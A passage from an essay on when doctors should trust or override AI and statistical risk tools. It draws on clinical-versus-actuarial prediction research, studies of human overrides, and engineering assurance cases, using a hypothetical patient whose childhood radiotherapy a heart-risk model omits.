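Lange's rule also works only if someone has the missing fact. If Ruth's radiotherapy were not in her records and she had never mentioned it, none of his four situations would obviously apply. The doctor would defer to the network and have no reason to feel uneasy about it.

### The duty to say that a case is outside one's competence

Human experts have a duty that helps with this problem. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors in the United Kingdom, requires them to recognise the limits of their competence and work within them. The rules for expert witnesses in the civil courts of England and Wales go further, requiring witnesses to make clear when a question falls outside their expertise and when they can't reach a definite opinion, for example because they have too little information. The second requirement covers an expert who knows the field well but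 knows too little about the case.

Because of this duty, if a cardiologist gives an opinion on Ruth without any warning, her doctor has some reason to think that the cardiologist found nothing in the case beyond their experience. The network produces its 12% for Ruth in the same form as it would for a patient just like thousands in its training data. Designers can make a system decline unfamiliar cases automatically, but without such a feature, the absence of a warning is no evidence that the training data included cases like hers.

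Experts do not always keep to the duty to stay within their field. Some misjudge how far their knowledge extends, and others give opinions on subjects they have never studied. The Prindle Institute (2023) uses the phrase "black-box expertise" for experts who announce a conclusion without making their evidence, method or reasoning available, which makes it much harder to notice when they have strayed outside their field. The duty works best where colleagues can examine the reasoning and a regulator can act on what they find.

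Since an AI system can't be answerable in this way, the people around it have to take on the duty. A developer can state which patients took part in the tests, and a hospital can check whether its own patients resemble them. With an accurate statement of scope on MYCIN's opening screen, a physician might have known not to ask it about cholera. But developers have to write such a statement in advance, and they can exclude only the cases they think of. A cardiologist who believes Ruth's case is routine may realise during the consultation that it isn't, when she mentions the hospital where she spent a year as a child.

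## Whether a good track record is enough

People who set aside a formula's advice because a case looks unusual are often wrong, though a cardiologist who decides during a consultation that Ruth's case is unusual may well be right. For about seventy years psychologists have compared experts with simple formulas that cannot make exceptions, and the formulas have usually done at least as well. If making such exceptions does more harm than good, doctors might do better to follow the adviser with the best track record without examining each case separately.

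### Statistical rules against experts

A parole board has to predict whether a prisoner will commit another crime if released. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) begins with the board in Pennsylvania, which considered many prisoners once they had served half of their maximum sentence. A board member can read the file and form a judgment, which psychologists call clinical prediction even outside a clinic. The board can instead put a few facts into a formula, which psychologists call statistical or mechanical prediction.

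Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, compared clinical judgement with statistical formulas in a 1954 book. He had only about 20 studies, but they strongly favoured the formulas. *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, credits him with making the comparison a central question in applied psychology.

By 1996 there were 136 studies in which people and a formula made predictions about the same individuals, and the formula never had more information than the people did. The studies covered medical diagnosis, success at work, parole violations, bankruptcy and much else. Grove and Meehl, in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, concluded that the formula was almost always at least as good as the people. *The Amazing Success of Statistical Prediction Rules*, by Bishop and Trout,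 reports that 64 studies clearly favoured the formula, 64 found little difference and 8 clearly favoured the experts. Those 8 had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl thought they were probably explained by chance together with the extra information the experts had.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) is the full meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, and the experts were substantially better in 6% to 16%. The usual gap is modest, and in many studies there was hardly any. But even a formula that only equals an expert is attractive, because it is cheaper and gives the same answer every time.

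### Why simple formulas do well

Bishop and Trout describe experiments which suggest that a formula's success doesn't come from finding the best weight for each fact. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinical psychologists to judge from personality test results whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. He then built a formula to imitate each psychologist's judgments. Of the 29 formulas, 26 were right more often than the psychologists they imitated.

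Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan went further in 1974 and chose the weights at random, making sure only that each fact counted in the right direction. These formulas still beat the experts. When an outcome is hard to predict and the available facts overlap, many different sets of weights give nearly the same answers, which statisticians call the flat maximum principle. Meehl compared an expert who weighs facts by eye to a shopper who guesses the bill by looking at a heap of groceries, when a till could total it more accurately without any insight.

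Dawes and Corrigan wrote that "the whole trick is to know what variables to look at" and then to add. This matters for Ruth because the problem with her tool is a missing variable, and the success of crude formulas gives no reason to think that changing the weights would make up for it.

Kuncel (2013) draws a related distinction from earlier reviews, which found that people collect information effectively but combine it less well. This suggests that Ruth's doctor should find out about the radiotherapy and then use a formula to combine it with the other information, provided that a formula exists that includes radiotherapy.

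However, more information does not always lead to better predictions. Bishop and Trout describe an "interview effect" in which admissions officers, employers and parole boards make worse predictions when they hold an unstructured interview and read the file than when they only read the file. An interview leaves a general impression that is easy to overrate. A record of chest radiotherapy is much more definite, and researchers have measured what tends to follow from it.

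We also learn little about rare facts from the 136 studies. If a decisive fact that the formula ignores is true of one person in 500, a study of 200 people will probably not include any such person.

### Peirce's problem

Someone may accept all these results and still doubt that they apply to Ruth. Charles Sanders Peirce raised the general puzzle in 1878. Bishop and Trout (2002), in *50 Years of Successful Predictive Modeling Should Be Enough*, illustrate it with a pack of 100 cards, 99 of them red. The other 99 cards can't change whether the next card is red, so why should the proportion in the pack affect what anyone believes about that card?

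Bishop and Trout think that experts who resist a statistical rule typically admit that it will be right more often in the long run but deny that it should be believed in the case at hand. Bishop and Trout attribute this to overconfidence. In one experiment they cite, people gave odds of 100 to 1 that their answers were correct, but only 73% of those answers were.

They also argue more directly that when a reliable rule and a less reliable expert disagree, the rule is more likely to be right. Suppose a rule is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and an expert is right in 700 of the same cases. When the two disagree, exactly one is right. The cases in which they agree add equally to both totals, so the rule's lead of 100 comes entirely from the disagreements. If they disagree in 300 cases, the rule is right in 200 and the expert in 100. Someone who sides with the expert in a particular case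 needs a reason to think it is one of those 100.

The uniqueness of a case is not a reason to trust an expert over the AI system, because the expert's judgment is also supported only by past success. Peirce's puzzle therefore applies to both. In *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989), Dawes, Faust and Meehl argued that long-run rates are relevant to single events, since a person forced to play Russian roulette once has reason to prefer a gun with one bullet to a gun with five.

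This is a good answer to anyone who rejects frequencies altogether. It works less well against an expert who has a particular reason for disagreeing, because the figure of 200 out of 300 covers all disagreements, whatever the reason. The expert might be nearly always wrong when disagreeing on a hunch and nearly always right when disagreeing because of a fact the rule ignores. The disagreements between this rule and this expert are one more reference class, and a doctor who knows about the radiotherapy can place Ruth in a narrower one.

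Peirce answered that people can reason consistently from long-run rates only if they care about everyone's results as well as their own. A hospital with thousands of patients is roughly in that position, so it can accept a rule that fails some patients if the doctors would fail more. Ruth has only her own outcome to care about, but unless she knows of something unusual about herself, she also has every reason to want the rule with the better record.

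### Broken legs

Meehl accepted that we should sometimes override a good statistical rule. His example was a formula that predicts whether a professor will go to the cinema. If we learn that he has just broken his leg, we should ignore the formula, however accurate it has been. Psychologists now use the term "broken-leg case" for a case with a rare, decisive fact that the rule does not include. In theory a developer could add broken legs to the formula, but no one could list every other rare event that might keep someone at home.

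Whether exceptions help depends on how well people choose them. Take again a rule that is right in 800 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and suppose that a person reverses 100 of its verdicts. Every reversal of a right verdict loses a case, and every reversal of a wrong one gains a case. If the rule was right in r of the 100, the new total is:

800 − r + (100 − r) = 900 − 2r

| Verdicts that were right among the 100 reversed | Total right after the reversals |
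|---|---|
| 80 | 740 |
| 60 | 780 |
| 50 | 800 |
| 10 | 880 |

Suppose a rule gives the right verdict in 800 of 1,000 cases, and a person reverses its verdict in 100 of them. If the person picks those cases at random, about 80 right verdicts become wrong and 20 wrong ones become right, so the number of right verdicts falls to about 740. If the person can find cases in which the rule is right only 10% of the time, the number rises to 880.

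People are likely to overlook the row for 60. The person in that row has correctly spotted cases in which the rule is less reliable than usual, but has still made the results worse by reversing the rule's answers. Evidence justifies a reversal only if it makes the rule more likely to be wrong than right.

Ruth's doctor has an easier task because the tool gives a percentage instead of a yes or no. The doctor can raise the 12% figure without reversing the tool's answer, or order a scan before deciding. A doctor may also reasonably accept several unnecessary scans to avoid missing one case of heart disease, whereas the table counts all mistakes equally.

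In experiments, people who are allowed to override a rule usually do worse than the rule alone. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded that experts see too many exceptions, so their mistaken corrections outnumber their sound ones. Bishop and Trout report the same result even for some people who had been told that the rule was more reliable than experts. The result was usually the same whether or not the people were experts.

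This may be partly because people see connections they expect to see. For example, psychologists once believed that paranoid patients draw people with large eyes. Loren and Jean Chapman randomly paired 45 patients' drawings with diagnoses and showed them to students. The students reported much the same connections that clinicians claimed to have found in practice, although the random pairing had removed any real ones.

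Experience does not necessarily correct such beliefs. An employer sees how the people they hired turn out, but never learns how the rejected applicants would have done. People also explain away their failures. In one study, people who bet on football spent more time discussing their losses than their wins, but treated the losses as flukes.

A broken leg is an unusual reason for an exception because it is easy to verify and almost certain to keep someone at home. An expert's reasons are often much weaker, such as an impression that a prisoner is sorry or that a patient is more ill than the test results suggest. These impressions may contain some truth, but they need to be strong enough evidence to outweigh a rule that is right 80% of the time.

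Bishop and Trout distinguish rules whose success we can explain from rules that work for unknown reasons. Their example of a rule we can explain judges the extent of prostate cancer from the patient's age, a blood test, a tissue sample and a scan. Doctors understand why most of these facts matter. Bishop and Trout allow an exception when an expert has a well-tested theory that points to a fact the rule does not use. In that case, they say, selectively overriding the rule can be an excellent strategy.

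Ruth's radiotherapy is a fact of this kind. Bishop and Trout warn that developers can usually build a new rule that includes the expert's fact and does at least as well as the expert, so the expert's advantage may be temporary. They also warn that an expert who knows that a fact matters may still give it the wrong weight. This is a real risk when Ruth's doctor corrects the 12%.

### Overrides at work

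*Clinical and Actuarial Judgment Compared* (2004) raises the possibility that experiments of this kind do not reflect the conditions in which experts normally work. Economists have since studied overrides in real decisions about jobs and bail.

In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test rating applicants for low-skilled service jobs green, yellow or red. The firms introduced the test at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it. Workers hired with the test stayed in their jobs about 15% longer.

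Managers could still hire a yellow applicant ahead of a green one. Those who made more of these exceptions hired people who left sooner, even after the researchers allowed for differences between the groups of applicants. If the managers had been acting on things the test missed, their recruits should have stayed at least as long as those hired by managers who made fewer exceptions. This evidence is about exceptions on average, so a manager with a good reason to reject a green applicant could still have been right.

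Bail is harder to study, because nobody can observe whether a defendant kept in jail would have committed a crime if released. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang dealt with this by studying a court that assigned cases to judges more or less at random. Since all the judges saw similar defendants, the researchers could use the outcomes of people released by more lenient judges to estimate what people jailed by stricter judges would have done if released.

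One study found that when judges overrode an algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Most of the judges who did worse made overrides that were no better than random choices. There was some evidence that the successful judges made more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and reacted less strongly to dramatic events.

So some judges can recognise real exceptions, even though the average result doesn't show it. Banning all overrides would lose their contribution, but letting every judge override would lead to worse decisions overall. If the court could identify the better judges in advance, it could let only them override the algorithm. It would then be relying on the judges' track records as well as the algorithm's.

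In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues varied whether radiologists saw an AI system's predictions about an X-ray and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. The history improved diagnosis, which suggests that facts from outside the image were useful, but the AI predictions did not improve it consistently. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own opinion, and treated it as independent evidence when both opinions came partly from the same image. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless someone could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to give a case either to the AI or to a radiologist than to have a radiologist use the AI.

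Doctors can also override AI advice too rarely. In a small trial of AI-trained doctors in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave some of them advice from a language model, with deliberate errors in half of the cases. These doctors scored more than ten percentage points lower on diagnosis than those who saw correct advice. Telling doctors to defer more would reduce the radiologists' mistake but make this one worse.

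### Testing whether experts know more

A doctor who is less accurate than an algorithm may still know something that it doesn't. Alur (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, describes a test for this that he and his colleagues devised. It works roughly as follows:

1. Find pairs of patients for whom the algorithm has identical or nearly identical data.
2. Measure how closely the doctors' decisions matched what those patients turned out to need.
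3. Choose some of the pairs at random, swap the two decisions in each, and measure again. Repeat this many times.
4. Compare the real decisions with the swapped ones. If the doctors knew nothing beyond the data, swapping should make no difference on average.

Suppose there are 100 pairs of patients, and the two patients in each pair have the same data, so an algorithm that has only those data can't tell them apart. In each pair, one patient needed hospital care and the other didn't, and doctors admitted one and sent the other home. Doctors with no further information would admit the right patient in about 50 pairs. If they admitted the right one in 70, luck would be a very poor explanation, because it would produce a result that good less than once in 10,000 tries.

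Alur and colleagues applied the test to patients who came to an emergency department with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors use the Glasgow-Blatchford score to help decide which of these patients to admit. Decisions based only on the score would have been modestly better than the doctors' own. The hospital could have sent home many more patients who did not need care while still missing very few who did. Yet the doctors reliably told apart patients with identical scores, so they must have used information that the score did not contain.

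This result weakens the case for following the score alone, even though the score does better than the doctors in a direct comparison. It doesn't support leaving everything to the doctors either. The best decisions would use both, for example by including the doctor's opinion in the formula. Bishop and Trout mention an old rule of this kind that predicted how long psychiatric patients would stay in hospital, based partly on a clinician's rating of how well the patient understood their own illness.

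The test has some limits. As Alur notes, it does not account for decisions that affect the outcome, as admitting a patient may well do. An algorithm with more data might also capture whatever the doctors noticed. The test can show that doctors add information across many patients, but not which patients' scores a doctor should overrule. It would also be hard to use for histories like Ruth's, because there are so few pairs to compare.

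### The false alarm of 1960

Ahuja quotes the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's account of a false alarm on 5 October 1960, when the United States' new early-warning radar system reported that several missiles had taken off from Siberia. The alarm was at level 5, which meant a 99.9% likelihood of an attack. But Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, was in New York for the United Nations General Assembly. Roy Slemon, the deputy commander of North American air defence, thought it highly unlikely that the Soviet Union would attack while Khrushchev was there, and the military did not respond. The radars in Greenland had picked up reflections from the moon as it rose over Norway, which the engineers had not allowed for.

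Khrushchev's visit was a broken leg in Meehl's sense, a rare and definite fact that anyone could confirm but that the radar system could not take into account. It made the system's conclusion very hard to believe, and Slemon did not need to know anything about radar to see that.

He had other reasons for doubt. The system had been operating for only four days, and a map in the command centre that should have shown where the missiles were heading showed nothing. So the system Slemon doubted had not established a good track record. The 99.9% figure was built into the system, and nobody could have checked it against experience because there had never been a missile attack for the system to detect.

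In this incident, an outside fact rightly decided the case, and a stated probability looked like a track record when none existed. The incident is weaker evidence against relying on a system that people have tested thousands of times. People also retell stories like this because the override was correct, while researchers discovered the many mistaken overrides in hiring and bail only by counting them.

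### When past success is a guide to the next case

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein started from opposite views of expert judgment. Kahneman was known for his research on mistakes, and Klein had studied people such as firefighters who often made good decisions quickly. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular enough that the available signs reliably indicate what will happen, and the expert must have had a proper chance to learn those signs through practice and feedback. They also agreed that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the intuition is right.

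Waters and Gobet, in *Trustworthy experts and untrustworthy experts*, set out similar conditions and add a long period of structured practice, usually at least ten years. Chess meets all of them, because board patterns are informative and players soon learn whether they have won. A roulette player also gets quick feedback but has nothing to learn from it. One profession can include both kinds of task. A psychotherapist sees at once how a patient reacts to a remark, but may never find out whether the long-term forecast for that patient was correct.

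Ruth's doctor does not meet the second condition. A general practitioner sees few adults who had chest radiotherapy as children, and would have to wait years to learn what happened to each one. So a feeling that Ruth "looks fine" or "looks like trouble" deserves little weight. The doctor has a better reason to doubt the 12%, which comes from published research on thousands of survivors and does not depend on intuition.

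An AI adviser's track record must meet similar conditions. It has to come from cases with known outcomes, and the world must not have changed much since. The next case must also be exchangeable with the earlier ones, which is Dawid's condition for applying a group's rate to one member. A record from one hospital may not meet this condition at another, as happened with the sepsis model. Even within the same hospital, a record from ordinary patients may not meet it for an unusual one.

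Even if a system has been right in all of its first 300 cases, we can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 1%. The record also includes far fewer cases of rare kinds of patient. On the invented figures for Ruth's tool, a test on 1,000 women would include about two who had chest radiotherapy as children, so the tool could be wrong about both and still have an excellent score.

If nobody knows of anything unusual about a patient, a good track record may be the best available reason to act on the tool's advice, and searching further for exceptions can make matters worse. But if a doctor learns a definite fact that the tool doesn't consider and that research links to the outcome, the doctor can no longer rely on that track record in the same way.

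The doctor still has to act, and advice with a weak track record may be better than unaided judgment. Bishop and Trout discuss the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, a twelve-item rule for predicting violent crime. Researchers developed it mainly with violent psychiatric patients in Canada and later found that it worked for other groups too. As far as Bishop and Trout knew, nobody had tried it on violent criminals in India. They argue that someone who has to make such predictions there should ask whether the rule would work better than unaided judgment, which has no record in the new setting either, rather than whether it would work as well as it does in Canada.

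Instead of accepting the tool's 12% for Ruth, her doctor can start from that figure and adjust it based on what happened to other survivors, which is better than unaided judgment.

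## Assurance that all relevant factors were modelled

Ruth's doctor can correct the 12% only because the doctor happens to know about the radiotherapy. Another patient might have a relevant factor that the model omits and her doctor doesn't know about. One way to protect her would be to require, before anyone acts on an AI system's advice, assurance that the system took every relevant factor into account. This requirement can mean several things, and nobody could meet the strictest version.

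### Three versions of the demand

The three versions below are reconstructed from rules engineers have written for testing expert systems and safety-critical machines. *Validating Underlying Knowledge*, a chapter on testing expert systems, comes closest to the strictest version. It describes a program that gives investment advice based only on a client's risk tolerance and spare income. The program's rules contain no logical errors, but they ignore the client's debts, fixed expenses and age. The chapter counts such a program as incomplete, because a valid one must use all the information the expert considers relevant. Developers may leave a fact out only after testing has shown that the program performs correctly without it.

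The chapter asks only for what "the expert" considers relevant. If no expert has discovered that an enzyme determines whether a drug works, a program could meet this standard and still give thousands of people the wrong advice. So there are at least three things that someone might be demanding:

- **Strict version:** the system models every relevant factor, whether or not anyone knows about it.
- **Known-factors version:** the system models every known factor that is large enough to change the advice.
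- **Search version:** someone has looked for reasons to doubt the advice, as thoroughly as the stakes justify, and has dealt with every reason they found.

The strict version repeats premise 3 of the four-step argument, or Hempel's proviso. It may well be true of a particular patient, but nobody could show that.

In the known-factors version, "large enough to change the advice" can be given an exact meaning. Suppose that Ruth's clinic offers a statin to anyone with a ten-year risk of at least 10%, and a scan of the coronary arteries to anyone with a risk of at least 20%. At 12%, Ruth gets a statin and no scan. An omitted factor would change this advice only if it lowered her risk by more than a sixth or raised it by at least two-thirds. If a factor multiplied her risk by 1.3, the result would be 15.6% and the advice would stay the same. But if she had two such factors and their effects multiplied,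 the result would be:

12% × 1.3 × 1.3 ≈ 20.3%

Ruth should then have the scan. So developers can't dismiss small factors one at a time. They also have to specify which advice a factor is relevant to. If the clinic offered only statins, Ruth's radiotherapy would not be relevant, because she would qualify for a statin with or without it.

### How an assurance case works

Engineers use a standard method, the assurance case, to set out why they think a system is safe. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a stated claim about a system holds in a stated setting. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides it into claims, evidence and argument. The claims describe the system or its surroundings, and the evidence consists of observations, measurements and experiments. The argument connects them in steps, each of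 which supports one claim with smaller claims or with evidence. The last step supports the top claim, such as that an aircraft's control system is safe.

When the top claim is about safety, engineers usually speak of a safety case. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to the British nuclear industry, which adopted it in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. Offshore oil companies and railways followed after disasters of their own. Regulators had found it hard to keep detailed technical rules up to date, so they set goals and required each operator to show how it met them.

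Bloomfield and Rushby use figures from aviation to explain why engineers can't simply test the system. A critical aircraft system is allowed about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. If all we know about a system is that it has run for some number of hours without failing, the chance that it will run that long again without failing is only about 50%. Testing alone would therefore take about a billion hours, or 115,000 years.

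Understanding the design makes the problem manageable. If it already makes engineers 95% confident that a system contains no dangerous faults, a period of testing without failures justifies a forecast of safe operation about ten times as long. To forecast 100,000 safe hours in the first year of service, for example, they would need about 10,000 hours of testing without failures. That year's experience would then help to justify a second year of service.

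A medical tool does not have to be nearly as reliable as an aircraft, and a few thousand patients are enough to reveal its common errors. Rare factors are harder to test. On the invented figures for Ruth's tool, a test would need about 150,000 women at her level of risk to include 300 with her history of radiotherapy. Doctors who understand how radiation damages arteries can doubt the tool's figure for these women without waiting for such a test.

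Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that engineers can have the same prior confidence in a system that uses machine learning, because its behaviour comes from training and nobody can fully explain it. They would trust the system as little as possible and surround it with simpler "guards" that engineers do understand. A guard for a heart-risk network might block its advice for any patient whose notes mention cancer treatment, but only if someone had thought to include that factor.

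There is also little evidence that assurance cases work. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that industries have adopted them mainly because they look sensible, and that they can become a bureaucratic exercise. A review made this criticism after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006. A hospital that demanded an assurance case for its AI adviser might likewise get a long document without getting better advice.

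### Looking for defeaters

A defeater is a reason that, if true, would undermine a justified claim. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three types, all of which could arise with Ruth:

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false. A scan showing a badly narrowed artery would be a reason to reject the claim that Ruth's risk is only 12%.
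- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence, such as a faulty blood-pressure cuff.
- An undercutting defeater is a reason why the claim might be false even if the evidence is true. The tool may be well calibrated for women in their fifties, but this does not show that its figure is right for one who had chest radiotherapy.

Omitted factors are often undercutting defeaters. Checking the test results again will not reveal them, because there is nothing wrong with the results.

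*Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for Bloomfield and Rushby's approach of the same name, calls for a comprehensive search for defeaters and a written record of how engineers answered each one. It also warns about confirmation bias, since people building a case for a system tend to notice what supports it. One remedy is to write a countercase, an assurance case for the opposite conclusion. Ruth's doctor could spend a minute arguing that 12% is far too low. That would be true only if something the tool does not measure had damaged her heart or arteries, so the doctor would naturally ask what in her past could have done so.

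It is hard to say how much confidence such a search should give. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a score that compares the number of defeaters resolved with the number identified, so 8|10 means eight of ten were resolved. A careless search can look better on this score than a thorough one. A team that identifies two easy defeaters and resolves both gets 2|2, while a team that identifies twenty and resolves eighteen gets 18|20 and appears to have unfinished work. Neither score includes the defeaters that nobody identified.

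Some doubts remain even after a good search. In Assurance 2.0, someone has to accept these explicitly before the assurance case is complete. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds a category of contextual doubts, which concern conditions outside the developer's control, and notes that monitoring a system in use is one way to manage them. However, one woman's radiotherapy would barely show up in such monitoring.

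### From a system to a single result

An assurance case normally covers a system in a setting. Habli and colleagues quote a British defence standard under which a safety case must show that a system is acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". For Ruth's tool, that might mean estimating heart risk in English general practices, but it would not mean Ruth's own appointment.

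The BIG argument (for "balanced, integrated and grounded") combines arguments about ethics, the wider system and the AI model itself. One of its examples shows how developers can deal with a known factor for every patient at once. An AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis might suggest a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure, for someone whose blood pressure is already high. Once clinicians identify the danger, developers can penalise the model during training whenever it makes that recommendation.

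This assurance is harder to give for a language model, because its developers may not know what people will use it for. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2025), in *What's Your Context*, warn that general-purpose AI can be too complex for assurance methods designed for a specific context.

Some assurance cases are more specific to the individual. An artificial pancreas measures the blood glucose of someone with type 1 diabetes, predicts how it will change and adjusts the insulin supply. Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, wrote an assurance case for such devices and marked where engineers must choose between a population and one patient's profile. The choice affects the thresholds, because people differ in how strongly they respond to insulin, meals and exercise. The device must also stop dosing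 if glucose is too low or about to become so.

Even with a personal profile, this argument covers all the doses the device will give, taken together, rather than any single dose. The device doesn't need a separate argument for each dose because it keeps correcting its predictions with new readings, as a weather forecaster does.

Chemical regulators do assess predictions one at a time. They use models called (Q)SARs, short for (quantitative) structure-activity relationships, which predict properties such as toxicity from a substance's molecular structure. International principles for judging these models date from 2004. The OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework* (2023) added principles for judging their predictions. A presentation of the framework, *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework*, gives the reason, which is that a valid model does not guarantee that each of its results is valid. It lists four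 requirements:

1. The input is correct.
2. The substance is within the model's applicability domain, the range of substances for which the model is suitable.
3. The prediction is reliable.
4. The outcome is fit for its purpose.

The OECD says more than 40 experts contributed to the framework. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) says it already worked in much the same way. When a company submits a result based on several predictions, the agency examines each one. It expects the company to explain, for instance, that one of two predictions was outside the domain and that the conclusion depends only on the other.

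*Applicability domain* (Hanser, Barber and colleagues, 2016) had earlier proposed separating confidence in a model, in a prediction and in a decision. Ruth's tool gives her doctor good reason for confidence in the model but much less for confidence in the prediction. Chemists have an advantage over doctors because two samples of a pure substance have the same molecular structure. A model that receives the structure therefore has most of the information that distinguishes that substance from others, whereas Ruth's tool receives about ten facts about her.

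Governments also have to apply general models to a single case when they face an epidemic. In *Enhancing Covid-19 Decision-Making by Creating an Assurance Case for Simulation Models*, Habli, Sujan and colleagues (2020) discuss a simulation from Imperial College London that informed British policy in March 2020. They distinguish two arguments that people tend to treat as one. A scientific argument uses the simulation to support a claim about what a measure such as closing schools would do. A policy argument uses that claim to support a further claim about what the government should do, and has to take account of costs, values and other effects on health. The Imperial report made policy claims without giving a policy argument for them.

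The simulation assumed that 30% of patients admitted to hospital would need critical care, meaning invasive ventilation, but this figure turned out to be much too high. One cause was that other countries' figures for "critical care" included patients with gentler breathing support. Those figures may have been accurate in the countries they came from, but the term meant something else in Britain. The modellers had listed many of their assumptions openly, which made it easier for others to find such mistakes. Habli and colleagues reconstructed part of the argument afterwards, so their work does not show that an assurance case would have led to better decisions at the time.

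### An assurance case for Ruth

The same method can be applied to one piece of advice. Take the original risk tool, which has no input for radiotherapy, and the top claim "Ruth should have a statin and does not need a scan". Her doctor might support it with four smaller claims:

| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth resembles the people in the tests | Her age, sex and lack of known heart disease match theirs | She differs from them in a way that the tests did not record |
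| The inputs are correct | A repeated blood-pressure reading and a recent blood test | The laboratory mixed up two samples |
| Known factors that would change the estimate are absent, or the doctor has allowed for them | A comparison of her notes with a list of such factors | The notes or the list are incomplete |
| Someone looked for other factors | A record of the questions the doctor asked | Ruth did not realise that an old illness mattered |

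If Ruth's notes mention the radiotherapy and it is on the list, the third claim fails. The assurance case has then worked, because the doctor can see that the advice not to scan is no longer defensible and orders a scan.

Now suppose the notes do not mention it. The doctor asks whether Ruth has been seriously ill recently, and she truthfully says no. The advice is still wrong, even though the doctor can support every row of the table.

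One weakness is that the notes may be incomplete. Among 10,000 women at Ruth's level of risk, 20 had chest radiotherapy. In the group of adult survivors described earlier, primary care records showed only about half of the radiotherapy, so the notes would identify about 10 of the 20. The other 10 would be among the 9,990 women whose notes don't mention radiotherapy. For these women, reading the notes reduces the probability of past radiotherapy from 0.2% to 0.1%.

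A direct question about radiotherapy would help more. The doctor in the example should have asked that instead of asking about recent illness. In the Hong Kong study, about 83% of survivors and parents correctly remembered whether the treatment had included radiotherapy. If the same share of these women remembered correctly, about 8 of the remaining 10 would tell the doctor.

The claim that Ruth resembles the people in the tests is easy to support if it covers only age, sex and the other recorded facts, but then it leaves out the radiotherapy. If it means that she resembles them in every relevant respect, the doctor can't support it without first showing that no relevant factors were omitted, which is what the assurance case was meant to establish.

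The fourth claim is only that someone looked for relevant factors. A doctor could therefore meet the search version of the demand and still give bad advice, though a better search would make this less likely.

Kaas and Habli (2024), in *Assuring AI safety*, accept this kind of risk. They argue that a claim that a system is safe can count as knowledge when a good safety case supports it, but only as fallible knowledge, meaning that a justified belief may still turn out to be mistaken. Their example is a system that predicts when a patient in intensive care can come off a ventilator. Developers may have good grounds for calling it safe in one hospital with trained staff, but lose those grounds if another hospital adopts it or untrained staff use it. Kaas and Habli think certainty is impossible for AI because a system's behaviour can depart from what its developers intended, its workings are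 opaque and people use it in varied settings.

They are reliabilists about justification. On that view, a doctor who asked good questions but got misleading answers was justified in advising Ruth against a scan, even though the advice was wrong and the doctor therefore couldn't have known it was right. A doctor who asked only about the past year has a weaker defence.

Kaas and Habli begin by imagining a clinician, Clara, whose patient Peter has chest pain. Clara fears he is about to have a heart attack, but a diagnostic system predicts he will not have one in the next three months. Exhausted, she gives him a standard treatment and sends him away. Clara could not have learned from even an excellent safety case for the system whether its prediction took account of the signs that worried her.

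### What automatic checks can do

A computer can carry out some checks on every patient. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, mentions three that engineers commonly add to a trained model. They can suppress its output when the input is unlike the training data, repeat the calculation in another way, or test whether the result is plausible.

A simple check for unfamiliar inputs works as follows:

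1. Developers choose a way to measure how far a patient's record is from typical records in the training data.
2. They find the distance within which 99% of ordinary patients fall.
3. If a new patient's record is further away than that, the system gives a warning or no answer.

A blood pressure far above anything in the training data would trigger the warning. With a suitable measure of distance, two ordinary facts that never occur together, such as McCarthy's male patient with amniocentesis, would trigger it too. The check also flags about 1% of ordinary patients, even though the advice for them may be good.

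A system can improve its accuracy on the cases it answers by refusing those it is more likely to get wrong. Suppose a system would be right for 900 of 1,000 patients, and it refuses 100 cases in which it would have been right only 60 times. It is then right in 840 of the 900 cases it answers, or 93%. The total number of patients judged correctly also depends on who takes the other 100. If a doctor gets 70 of them right, the total rises to 910, but if the doctor gets only 50 right, it falls to 890.

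Developers can also run several models and refer a case to a doctor when the models disagree. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend such diversity because different components are less likely to fail in the same way. It helps most when the components also receive different information. Three networks that read the same notes may make different mistakes, but all of them lack any information the notes leave out.

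Burton's formal definition of safety shows the same limitation. For every input i, it requires:

A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

M(i) is the system's output for input i. A(i) means that the input meets the developers' assumptions about where and how people will use the system, and G is the guarantee that the output must then satisfy. Burton notes that nobody can prove this for every input to a realistic system. Developers instead measure how often the guarantee fails in a sample and accept the system if the rate is low enough. This failure rate is another average. Also, i includes only the information the system receives.

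### Two patients with the same record

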